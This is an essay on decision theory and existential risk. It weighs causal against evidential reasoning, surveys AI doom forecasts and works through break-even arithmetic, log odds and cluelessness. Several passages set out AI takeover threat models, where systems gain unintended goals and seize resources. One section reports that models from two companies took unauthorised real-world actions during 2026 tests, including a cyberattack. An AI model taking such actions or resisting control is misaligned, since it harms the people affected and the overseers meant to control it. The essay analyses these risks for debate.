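Decision theorists disagree about what it means for an option to change a probability. Causal decision theorists count only what the option would bring about. Evidential decision theorists consider how likely each outcome is given that you choose the option, so they also count what your choice reveals about things you can't affect.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the difference. Two prisoners must decide separately whether to confess. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing gives a shorter sentence whatever the other prisoner does, so causal theory recommends it. But suppose the prisoners are so alike that each is 80% confident the other will make the same choice. Then someone who confesses can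 expect 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, while someone who stays silent can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, so evidential theory recommends silence.

Suppose that fifty governments decide in secret, at the same moment, whether to spend their money on clinics or on preventing extinction. Humanity survives only if at least forty choose prevention. One government is sure that the other 49 will all choose the same thing, and is 80% confident that their choice will match its own. Its choice can't change the outcome, because either 49 other governments will fund prevention or none will. A causal theorist therefore puts the survival effect at zero, judges the ending unavoidable for this government, and concludes that it should open the clinics. An evidential theorist puts the chance of survival at 80% if the government chooses prevention and 20% if it doesn't. That is a survival effect of 60 percentage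 points, so the path argument doesn't apply.

Philosophers have argued about such cases for over fifty years without agreeing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) favours a third theory, functional decision theory, which treats people who reason in the same way as if one decision settled what all of them do. The paper claims that causal theory makes nearly every vote pointless, while functional theory gives people a straightforward reason to vote if they want like-minded people to vote too. The claim about causal theory is too strong, because an altruist may have a good causal reason to vote. But functional theory clearly applies to doom, since it implies that the fifty governments should choose prevention if they really do reason alike.

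*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist should lean towards evidential decision theory even without being convinced by it. On this view, people who are unsure which theory is right should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. Having many similar decision-makers raises the stakes for evidential theory but not for causal theory, so with enough of them the altruist should do what evidential theory recommends. A sceptic might worry that letting the stakes settle a disagreement between theories is too much like paying Pascal's mugger. The argument also depends on the decision-makers being alike. Real governments have different voters, budgets and enemies, so one government's choice may be weak evidence about another's.

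### If everyone concludes that nothing helps

If the example is changed so that survival takes all fifty governments, and we no longer assume how alike they are, then whatever they all expect of one another will come true. If each government expects the others to refuse, it will correctly conclude that its own money can't prevent the extinction and will open clinics instead, so everyone will die. If each expects the others to pay, it will see that its own contribution is decisive and will pay too, so everyone will live.

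A forecast of doom can be accurate even though the people it concerns could have prevented it. Dummett distinguishes between predicting the future from causal laws and knowing it because of what you intend to do. An astronomer who sees that an asteroid will hit the Earth is predicting from causal laws. A student who has decided not to study knows from her own intention that she will fail. She can't use the coming failure as her reason for not studying, because it depends on that decision. Likewise, if fifty governments together forecast doom on the grounds that none of them will act, they can't use that doom as their reason for not acting.

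A single government is in a harder position, because the other 49 might refuse. The same goes for members of the WorldsEnd movement, who give up on AI alignment. A few people dropping out might make no difference, but if every alignment researcher joined, the movement could cause the ending it had assumed was unavoidable.

No amount of optimism would help against the large bomb, but when the obstacle is what others will do, a government has more than two options. It can promise to pay for prevention on condition that the other 49 make the same promise. If they all do, humanity survives. If any refuses, the government can still open the clinics, and it will have lost little more than the time it took to ask.

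## Whether AI doom estimates describe an unavoidable catastrophe

The most pessimistic of the well-known AI forecasts is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They give no percentage, but they plainly mean that this is close to certain.

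Soares gave the reasoning in an interview, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Engineers understand the process that trains a modern AI but not the result, so a system may end up with goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a superintelligence that took the world's resources would kill people as a side effect, much as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper. Engineers can learn from failures while their systems are still too weak to escape, but Soares thinks the first failure with a system strong enough to take over would leave no chance to try again.

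All of this is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Soares also told Jon Bateman, according to a machine-made transcript, "I'm not here saying we're going to die." He wants governments to freeze the race to superintelligence, and compares this to the international ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer. In *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, on the book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky add that living under the threat of annihilation is no reason to stop fighting it.

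Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of doom is 99% if the companies carry on and 10% under a freeze that holds. The freeze then raises the chance of survival by 89 percentage points. A government deciding whether to sign can't set extinction aside as something both options share, so the path argument doesn't apply to that decision. The collapse argument doesn't apply either, because it requires extinction to be close to certain, and the authors think it is close to certain only if somebody builds the AI they are trying to stop.

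### Whether a freeze could hold

Much therefore depends on whether governments could stop everyone. Soares admitted that a freeze had little support in 2025, which he attributed to people not having noticed the problem. He thought Chinese officials had signalled some openness to cooperation. He relies first on each country recognising that losing control of a superintelligence is against its own interests. He would then turn to monitoring under a treaty, sabotage like the Stuxnet computer virus attack on Iran's nuclear programme, and, as a last resort, military force.

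The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals shows that countries can give up a profitable technology together, but it was an easier case than AI. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and nobody feared that a rival could dominate the world by secretly breaking the ban. The closest Soares comes to offering a substitute is to say that chatbots, self-driving cars and medical AI could continue under a freeze.

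Someone who accepts the book's claim but thinks that no freeze could hold has to conclude that everyone is probably going to die. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* describes when a freeze could work and when it might not. The commenter assumes that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI and that nobody could reliably align it. If human-level AI needs vastly more computing power than today's best models, a permanent halt enforced by China and the United States would be enough. But if it takes only a training run costing less than $50 million and ideas simple enough to fit in a few papers, perhaps no policy would be enough. The second case describes a catastrophe that governments couldn't prevent, but it depends on a guess about how cheap human-level AI will be to build.

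Another commenter objects that estimates based on present techniques may greatly overstate the risk, because companies will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist by then. The book's phrase "anything remotely like" covers a good deal of future progress, though nobody can say exactly how much. If the methods change enough, the book's claim could be true but have little bearing on the superintelligence that someone eventually builds.

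Yudkowsky dislikes it when people exchange p(doom) figures. In the thread reproduced in the post, he says that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given a particular course of action. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Someone replied that this doesn't specify whose policy it is, and that a treaty, an American regulation and a change of heart among the heads of the leading labs are very different.

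### A 99% estimate for a 10 to 20% possibility

The 2026 post *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* is about making plans that pay off if humanity survives. A commenter asked whether AI was more than 99% likely to kill everyone soon. The author replied that this was roughly right if Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started recursive self-improvement within a year. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then builds even better AI. But the author put the chance of Anthropic starting this within a year at only 10 to 20%.

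Let a be the chance that the company starts within the year, and d the probability of doom if it doesn't. Then:

p(doom) = a × 0.99 + (1 − a) × d

The first term is 0.099 if a is 10% and 0.198 if a is 20%, so this scenario contributes between about 10 and 20 percentage points to the overall estimate. The author declined to put a number on d. If self-improvement doesn't start soon, something will have prevented it, and the author didn't know how that would affect later development. The overall figure could therefore be almost anything from 10% upwards:

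| Doom if the company doesn't start within the year | Overall, with a 10% chance of a start | Overall, with a 20% chance of a start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% |

Quoting the 99% as the author's p(doom) could be exactly right or could overstate it tenfold. The missing number also includes the possibility that a rival starts self-improvement in the same year, and everything that could happen in later decades.

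It also determines how much stopping the company would help. If a is 20%, making sure that the company doesn't start raises the chance of survival by 0.2 × (0.99 − d), which is 9.8 percentage points if d is 50%, 1.8 points if d is 90%, and nothing if d is 99%. In the last case, somebody else builds the same thing later, with the same result. This calculation assumes that d is the same whatever prevents the start, which can't be quite right, because a treaty that binds every company would surely leave humanity safer than a technical setback at one of them.

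The author's best guess is a disastrous race "where I can't much affect the outcome", and the post also mentions joining a protest to stop that race. These positions are consistent because governments may be able to change an outcome that one protester can't.

### What the other estimates measure

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its foundation's board in September 2026, gave some of the most alarming recent estimates. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that, in lectures in Toronto that November, he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development sharply, but thought the risk would be "exceptionally high" even then. In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year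 nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

These figures vary with what people do, so they don't describe an unavoidable catastrophe. However, Christiano gives no number for the three-year risk if AI development is slowed, so it's unclear how much slowing it would improve the odds of survival. If slowing it cut the risk from 50% to 40%, he might well still call the risk exceptionally high.

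The figures are also about takeover, which need not mean extinction. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems run things and people are as unable to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is stronger than the passages the article quotes. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half.

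Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) attaches the condition "without proper safeguards" to the figure, but the words that Nolan quotes don't include it. If the condition applies, the figure estimates how dangerous AI would be if nobody took precautions, rather than Hubinger's overall forecast, which would already allow for the chance that precautions work. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, which is a much weaker claim than that no plan is possible.

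Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several other figures. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that leave people alive. Axios reports no time limit or condition for any of these three figures.

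Surveys include more people, but their estimates aren't much more precise. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical answer rose from 5% for extinction or something similarly severe to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction that way can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The answers are inconsistent, so they are rough impressions. They are also four years old, and don't show which policies would raise or lower the risk.

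People with low estimates don't necessarily want less done. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone or takes control of the world from humans. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes him calling that figure insane and saying that the world should do a lot more to prevent a catastrophe. On his estimate, no policy could reduce this risk by more than 2.6 percentage points. If all of that risk were extinction, removing it would save an expected 208 million of today's eight billion people.

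*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares humanity to a patient with a terminal illness and no known treatment. Its forecast covers all outcomes, including those in which nobody builds superintelligent AI, and it gives 3% and 5% as tentative guesses at the chance of survival. It allows that an experimental treatment might work, and describes "creating space for miracles", which means acting now so that humanity could make better use of a stroke of luck. Its author thinks this work probably won't help, but continues because it might slightly improve the chance of survival.

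### Attempts to slow AI down in 2026

A conditional forecast would be little comfort if companies and governments could not slow down. Some evidence on whether they can comes from accidents during tests in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, and Fortune (2026) reports that they paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

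So a leading company can interrupt its own work when something alarms it, but the interruptions did not stop the race. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them a strong reason to keep up with each other.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Having such tools would not itself slow anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September. He called the race towards self-improving AI risky, and supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company. But he also argued that making later AI safe will require more powerful AI, which gives a company a reason to keep building.

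Governments had done less. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. Fortune quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urging countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it is too late. Neither the proposal nor the appeal binds any company, though treaties often begin this way.

Christiano made the most specific case for a pause. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company built something dangerous and then slowed down, a thief could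 continue at full speed. Christiano thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one, but he acknowledged that few people share his view. A pause at those two companies would also leave others free to continue.

None of this measures whether the pauses improved humanity's chances of survival, since nobody can rerun 2026 without them. A pause might also only move the danger to a later date. The evidence does show that the people running AI development have options and sometimes use them, at least for a while. That counts against the idea that the race is outside anyone's control, but it is weak evidence that anyone could hold it back for decades.

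### Who could call the ending unavoidable

None of these forecasters says that extinction is equally likely whatever governments do. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that one course of action would lead to extinction, and they campaign for a different one. The slow guide presents doom as nearly certain overall, but leaves room for luck and effort. The commenter who worried about cheap training runs describes an outcome that no policy could prevent, but only as a possibility.

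Claims that a stop is impossible are more common and are usually about politics. Soares said that many people in the field who give a 25 or 30% chance of doom say they don't believe a stop is possible, rather than defending the gamble. He thinks that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it and build a better one. But a city controls its bridge, while no single company or country controls AI.

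A single company is the most plausible example of a chooser who can't change the outcome, because its rivals may build the same system anyway. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. But a company with that fear must think it would build the system more safely than its competitors would, and therefore that its own choice changes the odds of a catastrophe. It can't also claim that the outcome will be the same whatever it does.

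In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out the same inconsistency. He complained of hearing people at AI companies use "probability of doom" fatalistically, as if their own choices had no effect on it. He also warned that it is easy to mistake not knowing of a solution for knowing that there isn't one.

The claim is more believable for a single employee, though still hard to establish. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, and asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Axios counted more than 110 million views of the post within days. Most resignations attract far less attention, and nobody knows whether this one made humanity safer. But an employee who is sure that speaking out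 can't matter is claiming to know a lot about how other people will respond.

A catastrophe can also become unavoidable over time. Christiano thought that fixing the companies' security would take at least months and perhaps a year, and he saw a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If he is right, companies that could slow down safely today may be unable to do so later because of theft.

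## The break-even point when survival is unlikely but can be changed

A government that can still improve the odds of survival has to weigh the ending against the path. In the choice between clinics and prevention, the clinics' advantage was the path difference minus Δq × S, the survival effect times the value of survival. If Δpath stands for the path difference, the clinics are the better choice when

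Δq < Δpath ÷ S

The right-hand side is the break-even point. The government should choose prevention if it raises the chance of survival by more than this amount. If the increase is smaller, it should choose the option with the better path, even though extinction would be far worse than anything that happens before it.

A high p(doom) limits what anyone can lose, even though p(doom) doesn't appear in the rule. If the chance of survival is 1%, no act can lower it by more than one percentage point, so the most damage an act can do to humanity's prospects is 0.01 × S. Gains can be larger, because some act might raise the chance from 1% to 50%. But if survival has at most a one in a million chance even under the best available policy, the chances under any two policies differ by at most one in a million. A path difference worth more than a millionth of S then settles the choice, even if nobody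 knows how each policy affects the odds.

### A health programme and a rival project

Suppose that doom, if it comes, comes in ten years. A health programme can save 100,000 people from a fatal disease. Each of them gains ten years of life if doom comes and 40 years if it doesn't. With q as the probability of survival, the programme's expected benefit in life-years is

100,000 × (10 × (1 − q) + 40 × q) = 1,000,000 + 3,000,000 × q

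Leaving out everyone not yet born, survival would give eight billion people about 30 more years each, so S is 240 billion life-years. Dividing the programme's benefit by S gives a break-even point of about 10 in a million if the probability of doom is 50%, and about 4 in a million if it is 99%.

The break-even point for a project that improves the chance of survival falls as the catastrophe becomes more likely. The people the programme saves would probably die in the catastrophe too, so saving them adds fewer years of life. The break-even point never falls below 4.2 in a million, because those people gain ten years even if the catastrophe is certain.

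The government could instead spend the money on a project that multiplies the odds of survival (the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom) by 1.001. This would raise the probability of survival by about q × (1 − q) ÷ 1000.

| Probability of doom | Programme (life-years) | Break-even point | Rival's survival effect | Rival (life-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 million | 10.4 in a million | 250 in a million | 60 million |
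| 90% | 1.3 million | 5.4 in a million | 90 in a million | 21.6 million |
| 99% | 1.03 million | 4.3 in a million | 9.9 in a million | 2.4 million |
| 99.9% | 1.003 million | 4.2 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.24 million |

At 99% doom the rival is still more than twice as good as saving 100,000 people. The programme overtakes it only when doom exceeds about 99.6%. (The programme also wins if doom is below about 1.7%, because the rival then has hardly any risk left to remove.)

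This pattern depends on the rival project multiplying the odds of survival. A project that instead added a flat five in a million to the chance of survival would lose to the programme at 50% doom and beat it at 99%. Whether pessimism favours the path therefore depends on how a project's effect on the chance of survival changes as the situation gets worse, and p(doom) doesn't include that information.

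### Guesses at what a project can do

A few people have tried to estimate how far AI safety work raises the chance of survival. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures this in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. Its simplest model assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, or about 10 microdooms per person. A model with diminishing returns gives 49, and one in which a tenth of the people do most of the good gives between 10 and 270 for a typical professional. All of the models assume a risk above 20%, and the post calls them extremely naive.

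*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how much the answer depends on guesses. The low estimate assumes the whole field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, which comes to a hundredth of a microdoom for each of 10,000 researchers. The middle estimate assumes a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, which comes to 10 microdooms for each of 2,500 researchers. The middle figure is a thousand times the low one, and the break-even point for the health programme lies between them.

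But one researcher costs much less than a programme that saves 100,000 people. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) cites a cost of roughly $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved for the best health charities, so the programme would cost several hundred million dollars. Suppose it costs $400 million, a researcher's whole contribution costs $1 million, and contributions simply add up. On the low estimate, 400 researchers would raise the chance of survival by 4 in a million, just short of the break-even point at 99% doom. On the middle estimate, they would raise it by 4,000 in a million, and funding them would be far better than funding the programme.

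The microdoom post values one microdoom at $40 million because it saves 8,000 of today's people in expectation, and a health charity can save a life for about $5,000. But this calculation gives both kinds of saved life equal value. In the worked example, at 99% doom, someone the health programme saves can expect 10.3 more years, while someone who lives because humanity survives gets 30. The programme would therefore have to save about 23,000 lives to match one microdoom, at a cost of about $117 million.

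*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* makes this adjustment. A child saved at age two who dies in a catastrophe at four gains two years of life instead of 58. The paper also discounts health work if AI goes well, since advanced AI might soon have cured the child anyway. Its author stopped vouching for the numbers after readers found errors in the forecasts, but both points hold without them.

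### Counting future generations

So far S has covered only people alive today. Suppose instead that survival would lead to 10^16 life-years, which is a population of eight billion lasting another 1.25 million years. The break-even point at 99% doom then falls from 4 in a million to about 1 in 10 billion. The project that multiplies the odds by 1.001 is now worth 99 billion life-years, nearly a hundred thousand times as much as the programme, and the programme is worth more only when the probability of doom exceeds about 99.99999%.

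No forecaster could tell 99.9999% from 99.99999%. With S this large, the path is decisive in practice only if the catastrophe is strictly unavoidable or a project's effect on survival is too small to measure. With S at 240 billion, the path can be decisive at odds that some people actually believe. The size of S therefore matters more than the exact p(doom). A value like 10^16 depends on the assumption that humanity, having survived once, will keep surviving. S is much smaller in models where the danger continues.

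### Log odds

Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, dated 1 April 2022, takes it as nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. It proposes that people judge their work by how much it adds to humanity's log odds of survival:

log odds = log(q ÷ (1 − q))

With a base-2 logarithm, doubling the odds always adds one to the log odds. Yudkowsky calls this one bit of dignity. The proposal is mainly about motivation. If someone doubles a tiny chance of survival and it still rounds to 0%, it's hard for them to keep working, but the same work counts as progress on the logarithmic scale.

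Yudkowsky had described the underlying curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about a company that builds trading drones and doesn't take security seriously. An investor hopes that some advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds against it are more like a million to one, and that tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one. That fivefold improvement adds only four chances in a million. The expert thinks it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or even 80% if a project started with a 15% chance.

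A graph of probability against log odds is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If q is the probability of survival, a small step in log odds changes q in proportion to q × (1 − q), which is 0.25 when survival has an even chance and about 0.000001 when it has one chance in a million. The next table shows the effect of one bit from different starting points, with survival valued at 240 billion life-years.

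| Chance of survival before | After one bit | Expected gain (life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 40 billion |
| 10% | 18.2% | 20 billion |
| 1% | 1.98% | 2.4 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 24 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 240,000 |

Every row has the same score. The score works well enough for choosing between two survival projects from the same starting point, because higher log odds always mean a higher probability. But it doesn't help decide how much of the path to give up, because a bit is worth more than the health programme in the first four rows and less than a quarter as much in the last. If the drone company's fivefold improvement were in humanity's odds, it would score more than two bits but be worth about 960,000 life-years, slightly less than the health programme.

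*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) compares halving a 50% risk of extinction with halving a 1% risk. The first triples the odds of survival and the second doubles them, so in log odds they look fairly similar. But the first adds 25 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds half a point. With a fixed reward for surviving, the first is fifty times as valuable. (The post doubts that the reward is fixed, because a risk that returns every year also affects how long humanity lasts.)

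If a p(doom) already allows for what everyone else will probably do, the last column of the table correctly shows how much one more bit is worth. A defender of the measure can object that bits add up. Twenty doublings of the odds would take a one in a million chance of survival to slightly better than even, so perhaps each doubling deserves a share of the credit for the whole increase. That would be right if the other nineteen were likely to happen, but someone who expects them should already put the chance of survival at about a third rather than one in a million.

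Log odds also mislead when people average them. Suppose one plan has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 2% or a 0.02% chance of survival, while another guarantees 0.5%. The first plan gives about a 1% chance overall, twice that of the second. However, its average log odds correspond to a survival chance of only 0.2%, so anyone maximising average log odds would pick the worse plan. Yudkowsky, answering a comment about this problem, agreed that absolute probability is what counts in the long run and recommended log odds for choosing the next step. His own effort also followed the curve, as he wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked closer to 50% and now allowed himself to try a little less hard.

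### Doubt about whether anyone can change the ending

So far we have assumed that the rival project has a known effect on the odds of survival, but a pessimist may be unsure whether anything could affect them. Let c be the probability that the ending can be changed, and e the amount by which the project raises the chance of survival if it can. The expected increase in the chance of survival is then c × e. Differences in the path are not multiplied by c, because people live through the path whether or not the ending can be changed.

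Suppose that c is 1%, that humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving if the ending can be changed, and that the rival would then add 100 chances in a million.

| | Ending fixed (99%) | Ending open (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme (life-years) | 1 million | 2.5 million | 1.015 million |
| Rival project (life-years) | 0 | 24 million | 0.24 million |

The programme is about four times as good as the rival in the last column, but the rival is almost ten times as good in the middle column. Some pessimists would look only at the middle column, because they say we should plan only for the worlds that can be saved, since nothing we do matters in the others. This repeats the collapse argument by assuming that a doomed world contains nothing worth having.

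The advice is sound when a foundation has already decided to spend its money on survival and is choosing between two projects that would treat people equally well over the next ten years. The doomed worlds are then the same under both projects, so they drop out of the comparison, just as a shared extinction does, and the foundation should fund whichever project does more good in the worlds that can be saved. But it is a mistake to use this reasoning to decide how much to spend on survival in the first place.

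Yudkowsky's objection to planning this way is different. He thinks people usually assume that their own scheme will work, not just that the ending can be changed somehow, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. When they meet another obstacle, they assume that away too, for the same reason. After five assumptions with a 20% chance each, the plan fits only one world in 3,125. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity does survive, it will probably be through something nobody planned on, and that the people able to exploit it will be the ones who kept looking at their real situation. He adds that desperate schemes tend to do harm, partly because their inventors dismiss every criticism by saying that we're doomed anyway.

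This claim about how people reason under pressure seems right, but it isn't an argument against expected value. Very few desperate schemes would look good under a correct calculation, which multiplies a scheme's benefit by the chance that all five assumptions hold, then subtracts any damage the scheme does in the other 3,124 worlds.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the strategy in Yudkowsky's post but disliked the slogan "dying with dignity" because it sounds like giving up. The title of his reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, uses a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Outs are the cards that could still turn a losing game around. A good player who is losing badly works out which cards these are and plays on the assumption that one of them will come, because limiting the damage, though tempting, usually just delays the loss.

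Ladish warns against relying entirely on a single clever scheme. Since nobody has a convincing plan for AI, playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for outs, such as talented researchers or policies that would give people more time. He thinks it's reasonable to work on one thing that any successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan is unlikely to come together.

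The best criticism in the comments is that nobody can list humanity's outs the way a Magic player can list the cards left in the deck. Someone who plays to the one out they can see may ruin several others. One reader pointed out that if an out is just things going less badly than expected, ordinary good play is better than a gamble. Another worried that a plan to do enormous damage is much easier to find than one that solves the problem, so even a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh many who drew the right one. Ladish granted the concern, but thought that people attracted to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and that a shortage of people trying to make good plans was the bigger problem.

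Another difference between the game and the world matters more for the path: in Magic, only the result counts. A narrow defeat is the same as a crushing one, so a player with a 1% chance of winning loses nothing by ignoring the other 99%. If humanity has a 1% chance of survival, the other 99% still includes ten years of life for eight billion people. Those 80 billion life-years are a third of the value of survival in the worked example. Playing to your outs is good advice about how to pursue survival, but it doesn't settle how much of those ten years to spend on the attempt.

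### Not knowing whether an act helps

The path to the catastrophe might still be decisive if nobody can tell whether a project makes survival more or less likely. Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. According to *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), James Lenman objected in 2000 that we have almost no idea what the actual consequences of our actions will be. This is awkward for consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what we should do.

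Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, replied that much of this ignorance is harmless. Stopping to help a stranger might lead to a dictator's birth centuries later, but so might walking on. We have no reason to think either outcome is more likely, so we can treat them as equally probable, and they cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cases, we have some reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones, with no obvious way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

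AI safety looks like a case of complex cluelessness. In the discussion of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, one commenter thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Another quoted a model whose default settings give a small safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, by someone who had spent two years working only on AI safety, gives complex cluelessness as the first reason to doubt that the work helps.

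If those 70% and 30% figures are right, comparing the projects takes only arithmetic. Suppose that, at 99% doom, the rival project has a 70% chance of raising the chance of survival by 9.9 in a million and a 30% chance of lowering it by the same amount. Its expected gain falls to about 4 in a million, slightly below the break-even point of 4.3, so the health programme is the better choice. If future generations are counted, the rival is still better by a wide margin.

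Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, think precise figures like these are arbitrary. They represent a person's uncertainty with a set of probabilities, and count one option as better than another only if it does at least as well on every member of the set and better on some. Suppose the evidence is compatible with the rival changing the chance of survival by anything from −5 to +20 in a million. The rival is then worth anything from −1.2 million to +4.8 million life-years, while the programme is worth 1.03 million, so neither option counts as better.

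The same reasoning could undermine the case for the programme. Saving 100,000 people makes the economy slightly larger, which might hasten dangerous AI or help pay for protection against it. If this could change the chance of survival by up to 5 in a million in either direction, the programme's total value lies between −0.17 million and +2.23 million life-years. Because that range includes negative values, nobody could then say that saving the 100,000 people is better than doing nothing.

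Kollin and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. During the next ten years, the programme clearly benefits the people it saves. The effects of either option on everyone's life after that depend on whether the choice raises or lowers the chance of survival. We don't know which, so bracketing leaves those later years out. Bracketing therefore favours the programme, and the path to the catastrophe determines the choice even though the catastrophe is avoidable.

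That conclusion holds only if we really don't know the direction of the effect. A catastrophe in ten years would kill the same people the programme saves, so we can't dismiss it as remote. If there were good evidence that the rival helps, bracketing would put the later years back into the sum, and they would probably dominate it. Greaves and William MacAskill deny that we are so ignorant. They think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100.

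Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident. They draw on Simon Friederich's examples of precautions that could backfire. Nuclear disarmament might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon. They add that there must be many possibilities nobody has thought of, with no principled way to assign them a probability. But it's hard to accept that, as far as anyone can tell, every attempt to prevent extinction is as likely to cause it as to prevent it. A general worry about unknown possibilities also applies to looking both ways before crossing the road, yet nobody is clueless about whether to do that. The worry is much more persuasive for a research project whose results a careless company could use than for better locks on a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens.

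Bracketing also has problems. The version that sets aside one person at a time can recommend something that turns out worse whatever happens. Suppose a project gives Ann a certain gain of 1. It also takes 10 from either Ben or Carl and gives the other 5, and nobody has any idea who will lose. We are clueless about each of Ben and Carl, so we set them both aside and approve the project for Ann's sake, although the total is −4 either way. Kollin and colleagues therefore reject this version and prefer one that looks for the largest groups of people whose combined benefit we can judge. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends the person-by-person version. Both versions can rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next. Kollin and colleagues argue that a chooser who plans ahead can avoid switching from option to option around the circle and ending up worse off.

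If survival is unlikely enough, justifying the programme over doing nothing doesn't require bracketing. When the chance of survival is one in a million, the most the programme could harm humanity's prospects is by eliminating that chance, an expected loss of 240,000 life-years. Saving 100,000 people is worth more than four times as much. This argument fails if S is 10^16, because the same chance is then worth 10 billion life-years.

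### Refusing to be ruled by tiny probabilities

With S at 10^16, a project that adds one chance in a billion to humanity's survival is worth 10 million life-years, about ten times as much as saving 100,000 people from a fatal disease. The project will almost certainly achieve nothing. Many people would refuse to let 100,000 people die for it, and would think a theory that implies they should is flawed.

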